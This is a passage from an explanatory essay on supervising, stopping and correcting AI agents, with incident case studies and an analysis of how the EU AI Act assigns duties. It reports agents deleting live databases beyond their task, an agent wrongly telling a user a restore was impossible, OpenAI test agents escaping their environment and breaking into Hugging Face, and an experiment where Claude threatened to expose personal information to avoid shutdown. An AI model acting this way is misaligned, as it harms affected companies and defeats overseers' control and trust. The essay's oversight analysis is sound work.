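Privacy limits what the shop can send. A customer's message may contain her name, her address and a photograph of her kitchen, but the developer usually needs only the purchase date, the date the agent read, the model's version and the wrong decision. Collecting data from many customers at once also protects privacy, but it hides rare failures. Anthropic groups similar actions together and leaves out groups that involve too few customers or actions, so an unusual fault at one shop would never appear, and somebody there has to report it.

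Trade secrets obstruct the sharing of information in both directions. The software firm's instructions to the agent are part of what it sells, and a shop's refund figures would interest its competitors. The model developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights, or to describe a weakness before there is a remedy, because attackers could exploit it. These are good reasons to limit who receives the details, but they don't justify withholding the warning, because the shop can stop the agent from reading scanned receipts without knowing why the model misreads them.

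### Approving some actions first and checking others later

People use agents largely to avoid watching every step. Gardhouse and colleagues think the EU AI Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to run mostly on their own. Anthropic also opposes rules that would require humans to approve every action. The company profits when agents run longer, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives an independent reason to doubt that such rules would work.

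The alternative is for a person to approve serious actions in advance and check routine ones afterwards. The refund agent could pay small refunds immediately but wait for an employee's approval before making a large payment or filing a complaint against a courier.

This could fit into the employee's two hours. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its models' actions for business customers were irreversible. If a similar share of the refund agent's 600 daily decisions needed approval first, she would review about five. At four minutes each, these would take 20 minutes and leave her time to check 25 randomly chosen others.

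Suppose a bad update makes the agent get 5% of its decisions wrong. The chance that her sample includes at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, on the first day, and 92% by the end of the second. If only one decision in a thousand is wrong, the chance is about 2.5% a day. She would take 40 days on average to find one, and by then the agent would have made about 24 such mistakes. Random checks find common faults quickly, but they are a poor safeguard against a rare mistake that does serious harm.

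The calculation assumes that she recognises a wrong decision when she sees it. To do that, she has to compare some decisions with evidence from outside the agent's database, such as the customer's own receipt.

Several products already offer more than a yes-or-no decision on every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Others work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask for approval only when they need to reach outside it. Some let the user edit an action before approving it, so an employee could correct a £400 refund to £40 without starting again.

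The hard part is deciding in advance which actions are serious. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a permission may not suit the circumstances in which the agent later uses it. A £40 refund is routine, but a hundred of them to the same bank account are not, so the shop needs to limit totals as well as single payments. A refusal is easy to reverse in principle, but a customer who gives up after being refused will not get her money. The shop should therefore check refusals more often than payments.

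The agent also can't be left to sort its actions alone, since Alice's assistant labelled its break-in high-impact and still went ahead. Ordinary code outside the model should block a serious action until a person approves it.

An automated check can handle much of the work of reviewing actions that fall between routine and serious, but it changes who is supervising. When Anthropic made its check the default, it took over supervision that many users had been doing only in name. Anthropic should therefore answer for how well the check works, including the 11% of dangerous commands the check missed in the experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic test the check against deliberate attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

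For the refund agent, the software firm has to build the approval feature, because it controls the code that decides when the agent waits. Each approval request should show what will happen, who will be affected and whether anyone can undo it. The payment service should enforce the limits too, so the agent can't bypass the approval screen. The model developer has to train the model to stop and ask when it is unsure.

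The shop has to use the feature properly. It knows what counts as a large refund in its business, and it must choose an approver who has enough time and can say no without getting into trouble. It should also check that the approver is still reading the requests, for example by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong one, as in Anthropic's experiment, without letting any money move.

A person using an agent at home has no staff and little technical knowledge. The agent can fairly ask her whether she wants to spend £80 on a class, but not whether a line of code is safe to run. The firm that built the product should settle technical safety questions through narrow initial permissions and automated checks.

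If the software firm sells an agent with no way to hold serious actions for approval, the shop should use it only to draft replies. If the firm supplies those controls and the shop turns them off to save on wages, the shop can't later claim that supervising the agent was impossible.

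## Who must stop an agent and repair the damage when it goes wrong?

Approvals and spot checks will miss some mistakes, and somebody then has to correct them. Correcting a mistake takes seven steps: detecting it, stopping the agent, undoing what the agent did, telling the people affected, finding the cause, changing the model or the system, and checking that the change works. No firm in the refund chain could do all seven alone.

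Suppose an update to the model makes the refund agent file complaints against couriers who delivered their parcels intact. The shop will probably find out first, because the couriers will object. The software firm might notice sooner if it compared complaints across its customers, since they would rise at many shops on the same day. Either the shop or the software firm can switch the agent off, but only the shop can withdraw its complaints. The shop also has the couriers' names, so it should contact those who never objected. The software firm has the logs and can rerun old requests with the previous model to see whether the update was the cause. If it was, the developer has to correct the model.

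| Step | Usually first able to act | Next in line |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Deployer, through complaints and checks | System builder, by comparing customers |
| Halt | Deployer or system builder, whichever is on watch | Tool supplier or model developer, by refusing the agent's requests |
| Reverse | Whoever holds the money or the records | Deployer, by correcting cases by hand |
| Tell those affected | Deployer | System builder, by public notice if it has no names |
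| Find the cause | System builder | An outside investigator with access to the logs |
| Change the model or system | The party whose part failed | System builder, by working around the fault |
| Check the change | System builder, for the whole agent | Deployer, before it restores the agent's permissions |

The parties next in line to stop an agent often have cruder ways of doing it. If the model developer cuts off the software firm's account, for example, the refund agent stops at every shop, including those where nothing is wrong. The developer should do this only if the firms closer to the problem don't respond.

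Several parties should be able to stop an agent, because a needless stop usually delays work by a few hours, while a late one lets the damage grow. But only one named person should be able to approve a restart, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone. Stopping an agent can also do harm. If someone switches it off after it has promised a customer a refund but before it pays, she may never get the money. The software firm should therefore make sure that an employee takes over unfinished cases.

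### PocketOS: a deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, according to founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

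According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, and nobody had asked it to touch live data. When a login failed, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deleting data.

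TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway let a single command delete a volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. It had also been promoting coding agents to its customers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give an agent access to live systems. These criticisms are compatible, because PocketOS left a key where the agent could find it, and Railway had made that key more powerful than its purpose required.

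The agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it, so the data had to be restored afterwards. PocketOS could not do that itself and began rebuilding its records by hand. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data has since been restored. Railway's chief executive helped to recover it within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). By then PocketOS and its customers had borne the loss, including a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

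Crane's post about the deletion drew 4.5 million views. A founder with fewer readers might have waited longer for the chief executive's attention. When only a tool supplier can reverse an action, it should have a duty to help and keep staff on call to do so. It could also keep deleted data for a few days before erasing it, so that customers have time to notice a mistake.

### Replit: an agent that was wrong about the damage

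Replit runs a platform where an agent writes software for users, and the company also hosts that software. In July 2025, on the ninth day of an experiment with the agent, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, discovered that it had deleted a live company database. He had declared a freeze on all changes, according to Tom's Hardware. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change live data.

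When Lemkin asked about restoring an earlier version, the agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried anyway and the restore worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit had built the agent and controlled the platform, so it could have carried out almost every step of the correction. Instead, the user noticed the deletion and reversed it, against the agent's advice. Because an agent that has just failed is a poor source of information about how to recover, the system builder should give users a restore button that works without the agent, and tell them about it before they need it.

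Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame Lemkin's wording. Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its restore system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases was the most important change because it limited what the agent could reach.

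### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the most serious of the three cases, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. It had trained the models, built the agents and given them their task, so no supplier or customer shared the duty to stop them. The injured party was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for this work.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI had allowed the agents to attack practice targets and install certain software, but had not given them internet access for this task. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

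OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report that August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads on-call staff to a test run; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected software offline and starts to fix it |
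| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
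| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and blocks the test from running at all |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The on-call staff in June had correctly traced the alarm to the agents but let them continue. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, which came from later runs. But it could have given OpenAI more than a week to find out what its agents were doing.

OpenAI had not found the whole cause before the restart on 7 July. It had closed the flaw it knew about, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the agents' improvised way of communicating, which another team had seen in May. The agents were still prone to look for a way out, and they found another one within about a day. Somebody has to check that the flaw is gone and also test whether the agent will do the same thing by other means.

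OpenAI (2026) stated in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later report, however, the alarm on 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network and came six days after the main break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attacks to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them.

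By then Hugging Face, the injured party, had done most of the repair. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it detected the intrusion, closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the matter to the police. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an outside review of the incident, wrote for the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The company could not tell harmless test code the agents had left behind from real malware.

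Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams more access to its models. Developers should have a quick way to give genuine investigators such access, since few victims have the staff and computers to run a large model themselves.

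OpenAI could stop its agents, but it could not rebuild another company's servers. It could give Hugging Face early notice, records of what the agents had done, technical help and money. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue and instead asked for the complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group later sued OpenAI.

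The request for records matters most for finding the cause. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue argued that people should be able to see what engineers asked an agent to do and what steps it then took. Otherwise they can't tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or the model. A developer may have good reasons not to publish everything, such as unfixed security flaws, but it can still show the records to independent investigators. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

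For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In June, the test had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a test and who may approve its restart, and it is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm. Such a system would also be a useful backup for a software firm with nobody on duty at night.

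The 30-minute rule suits tests, which can usually wait. It would also suit a refund agent, because employees can take over for a few hours. An agent that controls heating in a care home would need a different rule, because switching the agent off could be more dangerous than a false alarm. Its builder should provide a simple fallback, such as a fixed temperature, so that staff can stop the agent without turning off the heating.

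### Faults in models already in use

The correction duty continues after an incident, because the same model may be running elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew the research model that had caused most of the damage, which disrupted no customers because it had never released the model. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every use of that family of models, but OpenAI found and shut down another version on 29 July. Since a developer can lose track of a model even inside its own company, one with thousands of customers needs an accurate list of who uses which version before an emergency begins.

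A developer can withdraw a model without destroying it. OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage. Keeping a copy lets investigators reproduce what happened and test whether a proposed fix would have prevented it.

Car recalls show why such duties can last for years after a sale. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify the owners and repair the cars for free. It knows more about the defect than the owners do, and it can design one repair for all of them. Both reasons also apply to a model developer. If the developer hosts the model, it can also replace the faulty version for everyone at once, whereas some car owners never bring their cars in. But fixing a model can change behavior unrelated to the fault. Retraining it to read dates better may also change how it answers an angry customer, whereas a new brake part doesn't affect a car's steering.

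A closer comparison is security updates for ordinary software, where the supplier writes the fix and the user installs it. For example, while investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found flaws in a program from the software company JFrog that OpenAI was running on its own servers, and reported them to JFrog. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the corrected version lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

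A model developer should warn deployers about a serious failure as soon as they can act on the warning, even if the developer has no fix yet. Warnings can also help other developers, whose models may fail in similar ways. Delangue noted on CBS News that Anthropic has faced issues like OpenAI's.

The duty to warn should last longer than the duty to repair. Retraining an old model is expensive, and a developer can fairly stop doing it on a date it announced well in advance. Warnings cost little, so the developer should keep issuing them for as long as it has reason to think people use the model. If the developer goes out of business, the system builder has to watch for new failures itself or move its customers to another model.

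How fast a developer should withdraw a model depends on the danger and on how many people rely on it. If the model misreads 3% of scanned dates, a few months' notice is reasonable, as long as deployers know about the problem. If it breaks into other companies' systems, the developer should withdraw it immediately, even if thousands of shops then have to process refunds by hand.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require developers to report certain serious events only if they happen outside structured testing. That would seem to exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. This gap would weaken the shutdown power, because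 the government might not hear about an event that calls for using it.

### When a fix breaks a working system

Deployers have good reason to be wary of a developer's fixes, because a fix can cause new mistakes. Suppose 200 of the refund agent's 600 daily decisions depend on a scanned receipt, and the model misreads the date on 3% of those receipts. If each misreading leads to a wrong decision, the agent makes six wrong decisions a day. The developer releases a version that misreads only 1%, which would cut the number to two. But the new version follows long instructions less reliably, which causes mistakes in another 2% of all decisions, or twelve a day, and would bring the total to about fourteen.

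The developer might see only an improvement, because its tests don't include the software firm's instructions. It should still test the model's general behaviour and tell its customers what has changed, including anything that got worse. The software firm should then retest the complete agent, since one round of tests can cover all the shops using the same version.

The shop has less to do, but it can't leave everything to the software firm, which may not know that the shop extended its returns period for Christmas. The shop could keep 150 past requests that the old version decided correctly and run them through the new one. If the new version gets 2% of such requests wrong, this test has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of revealing at least one mistake. An employee would need to read only the decisions that changed.

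This test has only about a 14% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in a thousand, so the shop should start with a low limit on refunds and raise it as the new version proves reliable.

All this takes time, so the developer should keep the old version available while deployers test the new one. A deployer that stays with the old version after a clear warning and a fair chance to switch is responsible for that choice. It has not had a fair chance if the developer announces on Friday evening that the old version will disappear on Monday, or describes the change only as "improved reliability".

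When the old version is too dangerous to keep running while people test its replacement, the developer should withdraw it at once. Until the software firm finishes its tests, the shop should let the new version only draft replies, for an employee to check and send.

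## How does the EU AI Act divide the duties?

The EU's AI Act will make testing, supervision and correction legal duties for agents with more sensitive jobs. A software firm that doesn't retest its refund agent may lose customers, but it usually breaks no AI-specific law. The Act gives separate obligations to model developers, system builders and deployers, and it determines when one party takes over another's.

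Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others are because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Annex III does not list handling refunds, so a hiring agent is a better example here.

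### What each party has to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must inform others about it. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

Duties to supervise and correct apply only to models with systemic risk, which are roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires their developers to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. Developers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model's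 autonomy and use of tools can help put it in this category.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires a developer to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to test how the model behaves as part of an agent, and restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. These tests might reveal that a model would break into other companies' computers, but they are not designed to detect errors such as misreading dates on receipts.

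The Code also covers who does this work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. The requirement to share information should help prevent gaps like the one at OpenAI, where one team did not know what another had seen the agents do.

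Under Article 55, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a presumption of compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues overstate the Code's effect when they write that following it creates this presumption. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, draws the same distinction and adds that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models.

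The builder of a high-risk system has the most duties. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. The builder has to design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it, so it can't sell a hiring agent without a stop control and expect the employer to make up for it.

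Articles 16 to 20 cover how the firm that builds the system must operate. *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes among the duties keeping logs, registering the system, and putting it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements before it goes on sale. If the firm later finds that the system breaks the rules, it must fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the deployers. It must also monitor the system after the sale and report serious incidents.

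The employer that uses the hiring agent is the deployer. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires it to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives someone two hours to check 600 decisions would be unlikely to meet the support requirement. The employer also has to monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

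If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the builder and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the builder first. Article 26 does not mention the model developer, so if the model keeps misjudging foreign degrees, the developer may never hear of it unless the builder passes on employers' reports.

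| Party | Supervisory duties | Correction duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Builder of a high-risk system | Build in oversight, logs and a way to stop; monitor after sale | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall; report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
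| Deployer of a high-risk system | Assign competent people; monitor; keep logs | Suspend use if there may be a risk; report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What applies already

Most of the high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the law on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

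The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that builders need. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Some employers may be exempt for longer, because the rules cover systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response.

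It is less clear whether the rules cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before their release, and OpenAI had not released the model that caused most of the damage. But Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development. If the exclusion applies, developers will run some of their most dangerous tests before their duties begin.

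### When someone else becomes the provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a deployer, distributor or other third party can replace the builder as the provider of a high-risk system after it is sold.

Under the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of three things. The first is to put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as when a recruitment agency sells a software firm's hiring agent under its own brand, though the two firms may agree to divide the obligations differently. The second is to make a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The third is to change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

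CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the builder did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. By choosing what the assessment covers, the builder can therefore influence who has to repeat it. For example, an employer that uses a hiring agent to hire managers might become its provider if the assessment covered only hiring shop assistants, but not if it covered every kind of job.

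When another firm becomes the provider of a system, the original builder is no longer that system's provider, but it must help the new one comply. The Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for example for testing. The builder may still protect its trade secrets.

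The builder is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Even a willing builder may not know its help is needed because, as CERRE points out, the Act does not seem to require a firm that modifies a system to notify the original builder.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies the rule names. Schnurr had already assumed that "components" included models, so the change mainly clarifies the rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the models under an open-source licence.

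The rule is hard to apply to agents that find services while they work. A hiring agent might look up a candidate's former employer through a search engine whose owner doesn't know it is supplying a high-risk system. Schnurr expects builders to have trouble getting written agreements from such services. The open-source exemption is little help, because these services are often free to use but rarely open-source.

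### When someone modifies the model itself

Under a separate test, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification, at one-third of that used to train the original model. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵.

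Adapting a model to read job applications would normally take a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little of it, so someone could do this and publish the modified model while staying far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and regulators should also consider how much a modification changes the risk.

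### Hiring software that changes after purchase

CERRE applies these rules to a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, adding performance reviews and attendance records as inputs and a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the original provider planned for all these changes in its conformity assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. If so, the retailer becomes the provider and has to arrange a new conformity assessment.

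The answer is less certain when only one thing changes. The retailer might use the system unchanged for every job it advertises. It might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could make it slightly better or worse at judging particular groups. Or HR might use the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion and lower the cut-off for the shortlist.

The settings page is the easiest of these cases. The vendor chose which settings to offer, so its assessment should cover the whole range, and an employer that stays within that range should not become the provider. Retraining is harder because the vendor cannot know what the retailer's new data will contain. But the vendor could specify tests that the retrained system has to pass, including tests of how it treats different groups.

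The vendor may also change the system, for instance by replacing the underlying model with a newer version that ranks candidates quite differently. The vendor remains the provider but may need a new assessment. Although the retailer has changed nothing, it should still check some of the new rankings before relying on them.

In CERRE's other example, a company uses a general-purpose assistant that its builder did not market as high-risk. The company connects it to a program that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. This new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the assistant.

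Now suppose the company simply gives the assistant to all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. CERRE raises the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions but mark the answers themselves.

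A summary can still determine who gets an interview. If it leaves out a candidate's nursing qualification, a manager who reads only the summary will rank that candidate too low. A sensible dividing line would be whether the person who chooses the interviewees reads the applications.

| Change | Who is probably the provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Retailer adds promotions, staff data and video analysis | Retailer |
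| Retailer changes the vendor's own settings | Vendor, if the assessment covered those settings |
| Vendor replaces the underlying model | Vendor |
| Company builds a CV-ranking program on a general assistant | Company |
| HR staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |
| A general agent starts ranking candidates by itself | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest. In CERRE's final variant, the builder adds planning and outside tools, letting the assistant act much more independently. Suppose a manager asks it to clear her inbox before Monday. It finds forty applications for a sales job, ranks them and sends thirty rejections. The builder did not sell a hiring tool, the company did not decide to use one, and the manager never mentioned the sales job.

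CERRE concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to such cases. A party becomes the provider by changing the system's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and documentation, which the agent's own behaviour does not change.

The builder could have prevented the rejections by making the agent wait for approval before sending them, and the company could have prevented them by keeping the agent away from job applications. If the company finds out and lets the agent continue, it is reasonable to treat the company as having chosen the new purpose. But by then the agent has already rejected thirty people. Whether anyone had a provider's duties when it rejected them depends on whether the agent was high-risk from the start.

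### Ruling out high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its builder presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. Excluding high-risk uses only in the terms of service is not enough if the builder's examples or marketing promote them. The builder must describe any limits clearly and coherently in all its materials.

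The builder might advertise its assistant to "every department", show it shortlisting candidates in a video, and forbid recruitment only in its terms of service. Under the draft, the assistant would then be high-risk from the start, and the builder would have a provider's duties when the agent rejects the thirty applicants. If all the builder's materials exclude hiring, the assistant is probably not high-risk, and the gap that CERRE identified remains.

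This is consistent with Article 25, which releases a builder from helping its successor if the builder clearly ruled out high-risk use. That release applies only if the builder's system was not high-risk to begin with. When a bare exclusion fails under the draft, the builder is already the provider of a high-risk system and has far heavier duties than helping a successor.

It would make sense for regulators to apply one standard to both questions, so that an exclusion is clear enough for Article 25 only if it is consistent across all the builder's materials. Neither text settles this. CERRE asks for guidance on the form an exclusion should take and on whether a builder has to back it up with technical safeguards. Builders of agents often should have to. If an assistant's terms forbid using it for hiring but it still ranks CVs on request, the builder has not done much to rule out that use.

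Even an honest exclusion can harm outsiders. If a company ignores it and builds a hiring tool anyway, the company has to assess a system whose developer need not disclose how it fails. The company is at fault, but job candidates will suffer from any mistakes. It would be better to release the developer from providing documentation and technical access, but not from disclosing known failures, because a warning takes little effort.

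The exemption for builders that exclude high-risk use doesn't cover the duty to make a written agreement with suppliers, so CERRE finds it unclear whether such a builder could still owe help as a supplier. In practice, a builder that has forbidden a use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it. A model developer can't use the exemption to avoid Article 53, because the exemption applies to AI systems and the duty to document a model is separate.

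The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, they still appear to be in draft. In May the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and in June CERRE described them as forthcoming.

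### Do fixed roles suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be assigned according to clearly defined roles. They think these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but not for agents.

A hospital example from CERRE supports them on the first two points. The hospital links AI systems from several vendors. One estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alert system, though unchanged, may now work worse because its vendor tested it with the old estimates. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the Act requires no new assessment.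 An agent that combines several models and tools could run into this problem with every update.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act sets the right standards. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent, but many tasks have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. A test of accuracy also would not detect an agent that pursues the right goal by unacceptable means. In an Anthropic experiment with a simulated company, Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

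The Act also divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose builder belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities still supervise deployers outside the group. If one of these systems wrongly rejected job applicants for an outside employer, the AI Office would investigate the builder and a national authority would investigate the employer. Each might need the other's evidence to find the cause.

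These are good reasons to change how the Act works, but weaker reasons to stop assigning duties by role. Roles let firms know their duties before anything goes wrong. They also let an authority require a builder to include a stop control without first proving who caused a particular harm. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that the Act's division of duties reduces some imbalances of power.

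The weakest part of the Act is its reliance on a purpose that the builder declares in advance. Gardhouse and Oueslati's paper and the CERRE paper both find that an agent's purpose is hard to fix in advance. Their agreement makes the criticism more convincing, because Gardhouse and Oueslati work for The Future Society, which campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, while CERRE's series had support or input from technology companies. A regulator could also consider what an agent can do. An assistant that can email job applicants without approval deserves closer attention than one that can only draft replies, even if their builders describe them the same way.

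### What the Act requires for other agents

The Act requires much less for an agent that is not high-risk. The refund agent must not manipulate customers harmfully or exploit vulnerable people, and customers must know they are dealing with AI. The software firm and the shop must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas before the Omnibus they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The model developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55 apply whatever job the agent does.

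When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Even for the refund agent, the Act does not require the shop to appoint a competent supervisor or suspend a failing agent, and it does not require the software firm to provide a stop control. Customers who lose money must rely on other law, such as consumer law or, for some kinds of damage, the Product Liability Directive.

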